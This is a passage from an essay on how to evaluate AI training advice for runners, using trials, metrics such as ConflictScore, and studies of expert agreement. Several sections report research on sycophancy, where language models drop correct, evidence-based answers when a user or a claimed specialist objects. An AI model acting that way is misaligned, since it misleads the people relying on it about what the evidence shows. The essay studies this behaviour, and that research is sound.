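Even with random assignment, this study relied on expert judgment, because doctors supplied the correct answers. That was reasonable because all three doctors who wrote the scenarios agreed on what each patient should do. A similar study of the 42 km plan could show whether the app changed runners' decisions, but not whether those decisions were good.

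A trial in Kenya measured what happened to real patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant that checked their notes and made recommendations. Experts reviewed a sample of 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they rated a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high when the officer had the assistant.

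The results for patients were less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77, which favours the AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 24 saw one without it. The AI may have prevented some failures, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

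One possible reason is that officers often didn't do what the assistant recommended. In 1,000 cases where it raised its most serious type of alert, experts judged 92 percent of its outputs to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases and partly in another 57.3 percent.

Whether people follow advice depends partly on how the AI presents it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. If this carries over to training, runners given identical plans by two apps could have different injury rates because one app explains its rest days better. An outcome trial would measure that difference, but a panel that grades only the schedule would miss it.

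### One runner and ChatGPT

*Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (Lee, 2025) reports on a single participant, Lee himself. In late July 2025 he was 24 and could run about 2 km without stopping. He consulted ChatGPT four or five times a week, uploading screenshots of his workouts, and completed 70 to 80 percent of the sessions. Nine weeks later he ran a half marathon at about 6 minutes 30 seconds per kilometre. That works out at roughly 2 hours 17 minutes, just over his target of 2 hours 15.

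The study shows that a beginner can finish a half-marathon this way. As Lee acknowledges, it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the improvement, since there is no record of how he would have done without it. Someone who goes from almost no running to four or five days a week will probably get faster on nearly any plan.

An evaluator can learn more from the conversations than from the finish time. When the runner reported a pinching feeling in his right hip, ChatGPT gave advice that few coaches would object to. It suggested halving or slowing his intervals, shortening the long run if the feeling got worse, and considering a clinical assessment if it persisted.

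Another answer contains a mistake. When he asked whether his weekly distance was too low, ChatGPT recommended increases of 5 to 10 percent a week. It then proposed a schedule that raised his distance from 29 km to 36 km, or 24 percent, excluding the intervals, which didn't change. The long run went from 12 km to 14 km, or 17 percent. The schedule contradicts the advice above it, whichever theory of injury is right and whether or not he finished the race.

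ChatGPT apparently didn't know at the start that he had had five operations on his right knee. The opening instructions gave his age, weight, exercise history and availability, but not the operations, which appear only in the paper's acknowledgements. A good coach would have asked about old injuries before writing a plan.

A single-person study can support a causal claim if it repeatedly switches the person between treatments in random order, a design called an N-of-1 trial. A runner could toss a coin each week to decide whether the AI sends reminders, then compare how many sessions they complete in weeks with and without reminders. This works for effects that appear and fade quickly, but it works badly for injury because damage can build up over several weeks and an injured runner can't start the next week fresh.

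### Choosing the comparison

A trial can only show whether advice is better or worse than some alternative. If the other runners get no plan, a lower injury rate among the app's users shows that the app beats whatever people do on their own. It doesn't show that the AI's advice caused the difference, since any plan, or even just logging runs, might have helped. Giving the other group a standard plan from a book would be a harder test, and would show whether the personal adjustments add any benefit.

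Someone deciding whether to pay for a human coach will want to know how an app compares with one, but a tie between them is hard to interpret. In the diabetes trial, a tie was encouraging because earlier trials had shown that the human-coached programme works. Nobody has shown that running coaches prevent injuries, so an app could match them without preventing any.

Comparing two versions of the same software shows the effect of the feature that differs between them. *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week randomised study of 54 people who all had an app for planning and tracking physical activity, but only one group's version included a language model. A developer could use this design for the 42 km week by giving half the runners the 15 km run and the other half a 13 km run, with the same weekly total. The result would show which version is safer, though both could be worse than no app.

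Evaluators also need to be clear about what the AI group received. In the six-month study *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), researchers monitored the AI's messages to prevent inaccurate or unsafe feedback. The precaution was sensible, but it means the results apply to an AI with a human supervisor, which most runners don't have.

### Choosing the outcome

A trial that tests a claim about safety should measure injuries, but it should also measure what runners are training for, such as a race time or the ability to finish a given distance. If it measured only injuries, overly cautious advice would score well, and an app that told everyone not to exercise would score very well. Many runners would refuse a plan that prevents a few injuries but leaves most people unable to complete their race.

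Adherence is easier to measure, since an app already records who completes which session. It matters because advice can't help people who ignore it, but high adherence to a bad plan is worse than low adherence. Comparing the users who follow the plan most closely with the rest can also mislead, because they weren't randomly assigned to follow it, and people often stop following a plan because something hurts.

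A plan can cause harms other than running injuries. It could leave someone exhausted, or encourage a runner with an eating disorder to train more. Evaluators need to ask people in both groups about such effects, because users may not think to report them and the app's records won't include them.

Some trials use an outcome that changes sooner than the one people care about. *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* is the plan for a randomised trial of an AI coach in the app for the Oura ring, a wearable sensor. Stiff arteries are a warning sign for heart disease, so the researchers can measure stiffness instead of waiting for heart attacks. Training load research has no early measure that both sides accept, because they disagree about whether the acute:chronic ratio is useful.

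Outcomes based on behaviour have the same weakness. *The effectiveness of an online intervention in stimulating injury-preventive behaviour* found no difference in how new runners used training schedules between those who were given online advice about preventing injuries and those who weren't. The paper adds that any difference might have been hard to classify as good or bad, because it is difficult to say what a good schedule is. An evaluator can count injuries without first deciding that.

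## Third view: grade how the advice reports evidence and disagreement

On the third view, an evaluator checks the advice against the published evidence, and so doesn't have to settle the dispute, wait for anyone to get hurt or recruit thousands of runners. Two graders who disagree about whether a high acute:chronic ratio causes injury can still agree that Frandsen and colleagues found, in the Garmin-RUNSAFE data, that runners with higher ratios got injured less often. An app that tells a runner this study confirmed the danger zone is wrong about the study, even if high ratios do cause injury.

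A good adviser describes the evidence correctly and says where it conflicts and which parts of the advice depend on the disputed point. For the 42 km plan, the adviser might give the undisputed advice to stop if a sore spot gets worse, and suggest cutting the 15 km run to 13 km while explaining that this suggestion depends on one large observational study that nobody has repeated. An app that only displays "run 13 km" gives the same instruction, but the runner can't tell how much evidence supports it or when to reconsider it.

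This standard is also fair, because an app can't settle questions that sports scientists haven't settled, but it can tell users that they are unsettled. The reference check in the BMJ Open audit is a simpler version of this approach. It tested whether the cited articles exist, not whether their findings match what the answer claimed.

### ConflictScore

Some automatic fact-checkers pool all the evidence. FactScore, an earlier metric, passes a claim if any document supports it, so a warning about the danger zone would pass with support from Gabbett's 2016 article alone. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a metric for answers whose sources disagree.

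A language model first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. It then compares every claim with every document separately, and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. If $n$ is the number of claims, and $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are the sets of documents that support and contradict claim $i$, the two scores are

$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of claims with both } D_i^+ \text{ and } D_i^- \text{ non-empty}}{n}, \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

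CS-C is the share of claims on which the documents conflict, and CS-R is the average share of contradicting documents. Lower is better for both. In an example from the paper, the documents conflict on four of six claims, so CS-C is 0.67, and CS-R is 0.38. The same answer would have received the maximum FactScore.

The metric rewards hedging by counting a document as support for a claim even if it supports only part of it. For example, documents about severe allergies contradict the claim that everyone should get vaccinated, but they support part of the claim that most people should, with exceptions for severe allergies.

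Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on 2,293 claims with their documents, and 1,280 of these cases involved a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93 percent of the cases correctly, with an F1 score of 0.94. When it reported a conflict, it was right 98 percent of the time, and it missed about a tenth of the real conflicts.

Many of these conflicts were artificial. In one, someone had changed the year a university opened. The dispute over training load is more like those in the part of the test that used real web pages on controversial questions. In that part, the model found 94 percent of the conflicts but also reported a conflict for about 13 of the 79 claims that had none.

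Some documents are hard to label because they support both sides. Such documents accounted for 11 of the 50 errors that the researchers examined, and mistakes in the answer key accounted for another 28. The paper by Impellizzeri and colleagues would be hard to label because it reports that the odds of injury rose with the ratio, then argues that the ratio is worthless.

Telling models to be balanced barely changed their scores. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject. With no instruction about disagreement, 51.3 percent of the claims by GPT-5.4 Mini conflicted with at least one source and agreed with another. Detailed rules about hedging, attribution and noting conflicts lowered that share to 50.2 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the same rules raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 percent.

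The metric may partly explain this result. A model that follows the rules might write that one study found a link and another found none. That sentence summarizes a dispute well, but if the software splits it into two claims, each falls on one side and counts as conflicted. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility, which makes the result weak evidence that models ignore requests for balance.

### One claim and five sources

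Suppose an app's entire answer is "keep your ACWR below 1.3 to avoid injury", and a grader compares it with five sources.

| Source | Type of evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gabbett's 2016 article | Argument from team-sport data | Supports |
| Zouhal and colleagues | Editorial | Supports in part |
| Norwegian football trial | Randomised trial, 34 teams | Contradicts |
| Impellizzeri and colleagues | Reanalysis, 34 players | Contradicts |
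| Frandsen and colleagues | Cohort, 5,205 runners | Contradicts |

The answer rightly scores poorly on both measures. It makes one claim, and the sources conflict on it, so CS-C is 1. Three of the five sources contradict that claim, so CS-R is $3/5 = 0.6$.

But the editorial counts as much as the trial. If two more editorials endorsed the ratio, CS-R would fall to $3/7$, or 0.43, and the bare rule would look better even though there were no new data on athletes. The labels also require judgment. The Norwegian programme used a ceiling of 1.5 rather than 1.3, and a grader who called the trial irrelevant for that reason would get a CS-R of 0.5.

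Counting sources can lead a model to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues had models revise their answers to trivia-style questions after seeing which claims were in conflict. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points overall. But one model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing was illegal.

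One remedy is to give better sources more weight. Liu and colleagues had a model rate the trustworthiness of each document first, which raised one model's accuracy from 85.03 to 85.19 percent. For training load, choosing the weights would revive part of the dispute. A trial normally outranks a cohort study, but this trial studied teenage footballers and the cohort study followed adult runners.

An app could also get a better score by padding its answer. Adding four uncontroversial claims that the sources support would cut CS-C from 1 to 0.2 and CS-R from 0.6 to 0.12, even though the bad advice would still be in the answer. And if all five sources contradicted a claim, there would be no conflict between them, so CS-C would be 0, the best possible score. An evaluator should look at both scores and the individual claims behind them.

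### Penalising false balance as well as overconfidence

ConflictScore mainly discourages overconfidence, so an app could do well by hedging everything, which would often produce false balance.

To penalise both errors, a grader can write down how strong the evidence is for each claim before seeing any answers, then deduct points when an answer overstates or understates that strength. For training load, the answer key might look like this.

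| Question | Fair account | Overconfident answer | Falsely balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a ratio above 1.5 predict injury by itself? | No, and both sides of the dispute agree | "You are about to get hurt" | "Experts are split" |
| Does the 10 percent rule protect beginners? | A trial of 532 beginners found no difference from a standard plan | "The rule is proven" | "The evidence is equally strong on both sides" |
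| Do session spikes cause injuries? | One large cohort suggests it, but no trial has tested it | "Spikes cause injuries" | "There is as much evidence against it as for it" |
| Does past training change the effect of a hard week? | Researchers disagree | Either side stated as fact | None, because balance is fair here |

A test of how AI handles disputed science needs some questions that aren't in dispute. An app that replied "experts disagree" to every question would be right only in the last row, but it would have got full marks if the evaluator had asked only about disputed questions.

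A supporter and a critic of the ratio could still argue over the second column, but they would be arguing about how to summarise a few published papers, which is a smaller disagreement than whether the ratio causes injury. If they can't agree on a summary, the evaluator could accept any answer between their two versions or drop the question.

Replacing this key with a count of cautious phrases would be a mistake. The main measure in Cheon's *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds up phrases that hedge or suggest balance and subtracts phrases that assert the consensus. That makes sense for the study's three subjects, climate change, vaccines and evolution, but for training load it would reward an app for confidently stating a disputed rule.

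### When the user pushes back

An app may describe the evidence fairly at first and then change its account when the runner objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. A runner might say that their physiotherapist considers the ratio nonsense, or that their coach trusts it. Neither remark changes what the studies found, so the app shouldn't change how it describes them in response.

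In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 770 claims from US government climate assessments. The experts who wrote the assessments had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters had to pick the same rating. Mistral-7B picked the experts' rating 52.9 percent of the time when it saw only the claim, but 4.3 percent of the time when the user added that several researchers favoured a very different rating.

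Giving the models more of the assessment helped some and hurt others. The table shows how often three models gave the correct rating when the user cited other researchers.

| What the model saw | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 4.3% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Plus the evidence | 38.1% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Plus the research gaps | 35.8% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| Plus the experts' reasons for their rating | 58.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

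Gemma and Llama gave in to the user more often after being shown gaps in the research. This is a difficulty for the third view, because an honest account of training load consists largely of gaps. An app that has information about every study's weaknesses may be easier to talk out of its conclusions. The recovery in the last row is less impressive than it looks, since the experts' reasons usually include standard confidence terms that a model could copy. The user's message also ended with a request to rate the claim "accordingly", so some models may have been following an instruction rather than reassessing the evidence.

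Tang and Lin (2026) made no such request in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. They had five models answer 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to determine the answer. They then told each model that another assistant, described as a specialist in the field, disagreed. The specialist gave no reasons. Accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

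Changing an answer isn't always bad, since some first answers are wrong. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $h$ the rate at which the model abandons correct answers and $b$ the rate at which it abandons wrong ones. With only two possible answers,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

which is positive only if $b/h > a/(1-a)$. A model that starts out 90 percent correct must be more than nine times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a correct one. In a further test, the disagreement came with a short argument. GPT-4o mini, which was right 91.8 percent of the time at first, abandoned 70.0 percent of its wrong answers and 27.7 percent of its correct ones. It corrected most of its mistakes and still lost 19.7 points.

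In a smaller test of newer models with 250 questions, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answer and lost none.

In Tang and Lin's test, the excerpt was supposed to settle the question, so a bare contradiction carried no useful information. In a real dispute, a physiotherapist's opinion might deserve some weight, and an app could reasonably add that some practitioners reject the ratio. A grader should penalise the app only if it also changes its account of what the studies found.

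Cheon found no retreat into false balance when three small open models answered questions about settled science from neutral, concerned or sceptical users. Llama-3.1-8B asserted the consensus about three times as often when climate sceptics challenged it. Koneru and colleagues found the same model easy to sway, possibly because they asked it to choose a rating, whereas Cheon measured the wording of its written answers. Its firmness also varied with the subject and the task, which a test of one question in one subject would have missed. With sceptical users, its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. Over five rounds of pressure about climate change, it became less firm about facts but firmer in correcting myths.

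The tone of a reply does not reliably show whether the model has changed its position. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies that 14 models gave to users who challenged an answer. The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, but they apologised, praised the user or otherwise validated the objection in 85 percent. Of the replies with an explicit apology, 59 percent kept the claim, so a runner who reads "you're right, I'm sorry" could easily think the advice has changed when it has not.

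When users challenged health advice, 57 percent of the replies deferred to someone else, often by recommending a professional. That is sensible for chest pain, but it doesn't answer the runner's question about the 42 km week, because professionals disagree too and the runner still wouldn't know what the evidence is.

Grading these replies also takes judgment. Two human experts sorted 100 of them by whether the model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, and they agreed on 69 percent (kappa 0.54). Agreement was higher (kappa 0.67) when the only question was whether the model had stood by its claim or dropped it.

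### What developers ask of their models

In their published guidelines, the leading developers ask for much of what the third view would grade. OpenAI introduced the current version of its guidelines on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the value of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

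OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an earlier update, dated 18 August, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Questions about training load often contain such a premise. A runner who asks how to keep their ratio under 1.3 "so I don't get injured" assumes that staying below that number prevents injury, which is disputed. A model that explains only the arithmetic leaves that assumption unchallenged.

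Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to show "appropriate skepticism" toward low-quality or unreliable websites. The instruction on skepticism goes beyond ConflictScore, which gives every source equal weight. According to Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the constitution also calls for Claude to be truthful and calibrated.

These principles describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the tests under pressure show that models don't always behave that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. An evaluator could use the 42 km week as a difficult case.

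### The runner still has to decide

The main objection to the third view is that a runner wants to know how far to run on Sunday. An app could explain the coupled and uncoupled ratios, the Norwegian trial and the Garmin cohort perfectly without helping the runner decide. More information might even make the decision harder, as it may have for the people in Bean and colleagues' medical study who had to choose among a chatbot's suggestions.

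Defenders of the third view can reply that the app can describe the dispute and still recommend a cautious default, explaining why. For the 42 km week, it could suggest keeping the weekly total but moving 2 km from the 15 km long run to shorter runs.

This default can be justified without knowing who is right. If the association in the Garmin data is causal, a session spike of this size causes very roughly two extra injuries per 1,000 runs. Someone who thought a causal link only 50% likely would still expect the shorter run to prevent about one injury per 1,000. That benefit is small, but moving 2 km to another day is only a small inconvenience for most runners. A runner whose race is three weeks away might reasonably choose the 15 km, and can make that choice more easily if the app has explained its reasons.

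This reply is weaker when caution has real drawbacks. If Gabbett is right that high chronic load protects athletes, an app that keeps cutting a runner's training could leave them poorly prepared for a marathon. Which plan is cautious then depends on the disputed theory. Anthropic's constitution also warns against being "overly paternalistic", and an app that always recommends less running could fit that description.

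A grader can still check whether the recommendation fits the app's account of the evidence. If an app says the case against session spikes depends on one unrepeated study, it shouldn't forbid the 15 km run as dangerous. It should also be able to tell the runner what would change its advice, such as a trial in which capping the long run made no difference. But two apps could describe the evidence equally well while one recommends 13 km and the other 15 km, and a grader who looks only at how they report the evidence would have to give them the same mark.

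## Does agreement among experts track the truth?

If two apps describe the evidence equally well but one recommends a 13 km run and the other 15 km, a panel of coaches could choose between them. Their verdict would be useful only if experts are usually right when they agree. The acute:chronic ratio is a useful test case because a distinguished panel agreed about it in 2016.

### The 2016 consensus statement

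The International Olympic Committee (IOC) brought experts together in November 2015 to review research on load and health. Each member searched the literature and contributed to a draft beforehand, and the finished review covered 104 publications. *How much is too much?* (Soligard, Schwellnus and colleagues, 2016) advised athletes to keep weekly increases in load below 10 percent, or to keep the ratio between 0.8 and 1.3. It described the model behind the ratio as "validated" in Australian football, cricket and rugby league, and reported that the likelihood of injury more than doubles when the ratio exceeds 1.5.

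The word "or" makes it easy to miss that the two limits can conflict. The 42 km week exceeds the first limit but, by the coupled formula, stays within the second. An app could cite the same sentence to approve the week or to reject it.

There was also less evidence for the ratio than 104 publications would suggest. Most studies of load and injury had measured how much athletes trained, without comparing it with their recent training. The case for the ratio came largely from Gabbett and his collaborators. Gabbett sat on the panel, which redrew its graph of the ratio from his article. Soligard and colleagues credited Hulin's team with finding that a ratio above 1.5 made injury two to four times as likely the following week. That fits the cricket study but is hard to reconcile with the rugby league study, which found a much smaller increase.

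The panel warned that it is hard to rule out other causes in observational studies and that no single measure reliably identifies an athlete in trouble. It extended the principle to individual endurance sports only "pending confirmation through research". Readers seem to have remembered the numbers better than these caveats. Impellizzeri and colleagues blame editorials and consensus papers for popularising the ratio, and note that these papers are among the most cited in the field. A coach who learned the ratio from the statement and now endorses it adds to the agreement without adding evidence.

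By 2020 experts no longer agreed about the ratio. Zouhal and colleagues cite a review from that year that found "level A" evidence for using it to prevent non-contact injuries in elite athletes. The same year, Impellizzeri's team called for abandoning the ratio.

Later consensus statements are more general about load. In November 2024, 29 scientists met in Copenhagen with a few coaches and athletes and agreed on 19 statements about elite sport. *Consensus Statements* (Bangsbo, Hostrup and colleagues, 2025) devotes four of them to load, injuries and returning to competition, and none of the four mentions a workload ratio. The four include advice to train less at the first signs of tendon trouble. The omission of the ratio isn't a retraction, because the Copenhagen meeting wasn't an IOC panel, although Lars Engebretsen took part in both. The organisers also required unanimous agreement, so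 the ratio may have been left out because the participants disagreed about it, or nobody may have raised it.

The IOC's 2025 consensus on preventing injuries in female athletes drew on more than 600 research articles, according to BMJ Group's *Gender specific supportive environment key to cutting female athletes injury risks* (2025). For young athletes, the consensus advises that managing load alongside exercise programmes may be critical for preventing overuse injuries, according to the Australian Physiotherapy Association's summary, *Preventing injuries for female, woman and girl athletes*. Supporters and critics of the ratio could both accept that advice.

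### Marking a sceptic in 2016

Suppose an evaluator turned the 2016 statement into a rubric and used it to mark two answers about the 42 km week. One answer repeats the panel's numbers. The other advises building up gradually and adapting the plan to the runner, but adds that nobody has shown staying below a particular ratio prevents injuries in runners. The points are invented, and the first four criteria follow the panel's advice and claims.

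| Criterion | Points | Confident answer | Sceptical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends small increases over large jumps | +6 | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts the plan to the individual | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives 10 percent or a ratio of 1.3 as the limit | +6 | Yes | No |
| Warns that risk more than doubles above 1.5 | +4 | Yes | No |
| Casts doubt on an established safety limit | −5 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

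Graders could easily have agreed on these marks, because each criterion is simple to check. Their agreement could have been perfect even though the rubric penalized the answer that has held up better.

The sceptical answer was defensible even in 2016, although most of the evidence against the ratio came later and a grader can only use what is known at the time. The panel's evidence for its limits came from team sports, and the Dutch trial of the 10 percent rule in beginners had found no benefit eight years earlier. The sceptic would have earned some credit under a rubric that kept the panel's caveats, so part of the fault lies in reducing a long statement to a few numbers.

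### Experts forecasting trials

One episode can't show how often experts are wrong. Forecasts of trial results are a broader test, and they can eventually be checked against outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion. In one study, researchers asked 137 oncologists for the probability that each of five cancer trials in their own specialty would achieve its main goal. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better.

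| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.33 |
| Individual oncologists, on average | 0.29 |
| The oncologists' pooled forecasts | 0.25 |
| Always saying 50 percent | 0.25 |
| An algorithm trained on base rates | 0.19 |

The oncologists' average forecast of success was 34 percent, close to the 40 percent of trials that succeeded. They were much worse at telling which trials would succeed, with an AUC of 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. Pooling their forecasts lowered it to 0.43. The sample of trials was small, though, and the confidence interval for the pooled Brier score ran from 0.16 to 0.36, so the study doesn't establish that the algorithm is better than a pooled panel. A smaller study of neurologists, covering three trials, also found that averaged forecasts rarely beat a noncommittal one.

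Pooling helped, but the reason is not encouraging for anyone who values agreement. If $k$ experts give forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ with average $\bar f$, and the outcome is $o$, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-o)^2 = (\bar f-o)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the experts' average score, the next term is the score of their averaged forecast, and the last term measures how much they disagree. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by exactly that last amount. If the researchers took a simple average, the improvement of 0.04 means that forecasts for the same trial typically lay about 20 percentage points from their average. If the oncologists had all agreed, the pooled forecast would have had the same score as each individual forecast.

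Experts did better in a study of researchers forecasting their own trials. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 104 trials whose lead researchers had estimated the chance of a statistically significant main result. The Brier score was again 0.25, but the AUC was 0.76, so the researchers had some ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. They lost that advantage by being too optimistic, forecasting a 60 percent chance of success on average when 43 percent of the trials succeeded. They were far worse at predicting whether their trials would finish on time. Their average forecast was 72 percent, and 13 percent did.

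These researchers knew their own trials in detail, which may be why they ranked them better than the oncologists did. Only 17 percent of those invited took part, so the participants may not be typical. Still, the result is some reason to use a panel's ranking of plans while discounting its confidence.

A coach who shortens the 15 km run is also making a forecast, and there is little evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. The one available comparison is unfavourable. Coaches surveyed after the Norwegian football trial believed in load management, but the programme made no clear difference.

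### Why physicians disagree about HealthBench answers

Agreement among graders is easier to measure than their accuracy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave on OpenAI's health benchmark. For each mark, a physician judged whether a chatbot answer met one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion. They marked 77 percent of criteria as met, and random marking at that rate would have produced disagreement about 35 percent of the time.

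Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4 percent of the variance in the marks. The choice of criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case. This remainder is only partly disagreement, because the statistical model had no separate term for the quality of an answer. It therefore includes differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agreed about. A rough calculation from the rate of splits suggests that these differences make up more than a quarter of the remainder. The rest combines physicians' reactions to particular cases with inconsistency in their marking, and nobody can separate the two because no physician marked the same case twice.

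For some of the questions, a separate group process had already recorded whether physicians saw any uncertainty and what kind it was.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that experts disagreed were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or wording was ambiguous (95 percent confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty barely changed the odds (odds ratio 1.01, 95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

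Low disagreement doesn't show that the science is settled, because physicians agreed just as often when medicine had no firm answer as when it did. One likely reason is that they were judging whether an answer met a criterion, which is often clear even if the right treatment isn't. Two physicians can agree that an answer describes the evidence as mixed, then treat the patient differently. Of all the groups of criteria, those about hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement, at 19.2 percent. Similarly, a supporter and a critic of the acute:chronic ratio would agree about whether an answer warns against a ratio of 1.4.

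High disagreement among experts is just as poor a sign that the science is unsettled. Ten coaches who see only "42 km, including a 15 km run" may disagree because some imagine a beginner and others a marathon runner coming back from a holiday. An evaluator should give them the runner's training history, old injuries and goal before attributing their disagreement to the dispute over training load. Most of the disagreement will remain, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

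The small number of graders makes agreement even harder to interpret. In 94.1 percent of the cases, exactly two physicians gave marks. If the profession were divided 60 to 40 on a criterion, two physicians chosen at random would still agree $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ percent of the time. Five physicians would all agree only about 9 percent of the time.

### The coin-toss model

When experts disagree, evaluators often use the majority's answer as the key. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, worked out what this does to test scores. If a share $p$ of experts gives the majority answer, they assume that a further expert from the same group gives it with probability $p$, independently for each item. Answering an item is then like tossing a biased coin, and the chance of getting at least $r$ out of $N$ items right is

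$$P(\text{score} \ge r) = \sum_{k=r}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

With 60 percent agreement, the expert's expected score is 60 out of 100, and the chance of reaching 80 is about one in 60,000. With 90 percent agreement, the chance of reaching 80 is over 99 percent. A reader who sees only the scores would think the expert was less competent in the first test, even though the expert is equally competent in both.

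A weak adviser's score falls much less as expert agreement drops. On yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses averages 50 out of 100 at any level of agreement, so the expert leads by 40 points when 90 percent of experts agree but by only 10 when 60 percent do. On ten questions at 60 percent agreement, the guesser would match or beat the expert about 41 percent of the time.

The difference reappears when the items are sorted by how much the experts agreed. Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists with several AI models on 500 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the majority view of five other radiologists counted as the correct answer. The table shows how often the three radiologists and Gemini 3 were right about whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

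| Radiologists who agreed on the key | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

The model looks almost as good as a radiologist on the disputed X-rays but is clearly worse on the undisputed ones. Disagreement also confused comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than the newer Gemini 3 on the most disputed items but worse on the unanimous ones. A second test, on about 200,000 mammograms, is less convincing because there was no independent doctor to compare with the AI. The researchers instead took the human answers from the same marks that formed the answer key, which guaranteed a perfect human score wherever the doctors agreed.

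An evaluator of training advice could report separate scores for items on which nearly all coaches agree, such as what to do about a worsening sore spot, and for disputed items, such as the limit on a long run. With a single average, an app's careless errors on the agreed items could be mistaken for reasonable disagreement on the disputed ones.

The model's assumptions fit X-rays better than they fit a dispute between two camps. A radiologist may side with the majority on one image and the minority on the next, but coaches who reject the ratio will probably reject it every time. If 60 percent of coaches trust the ratio and every question depends on it, they will score close to 100 and the critics close to 0. The average is still 60, but scores above 80 are now common, and they reflect which camp a coach belongs to.

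An AI could also score above the supposed ceiling without giving better advice. The 60 percent figure applies to someone who answers like a randomly chosen expert. A model that gave the majority answer on every item, like the grader that always gives the physicians' usual verdict, would score 100 percent.

### Clearly good and clearly bad answers

Defenders of expert grading can reply that these problems mostly concern borderline cases. Consistent with this, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over those in between. When the pass rate was above 94 percent, the physicians split in only 1.9 percent of cases.

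Part of this pattern is true by definition, because the researchers used the same marks to judge an answer's quality and to measure disagreement about it. If almost everyone passes an answer, there can't be much disagreement. A weaker version of the pattern survived when they left out the case in question. The published figures are also stronger evidence for good answers than for bad ones, since the lowest band covers all pass rates under 50 percent and had splits in 38.5 percent of cases.

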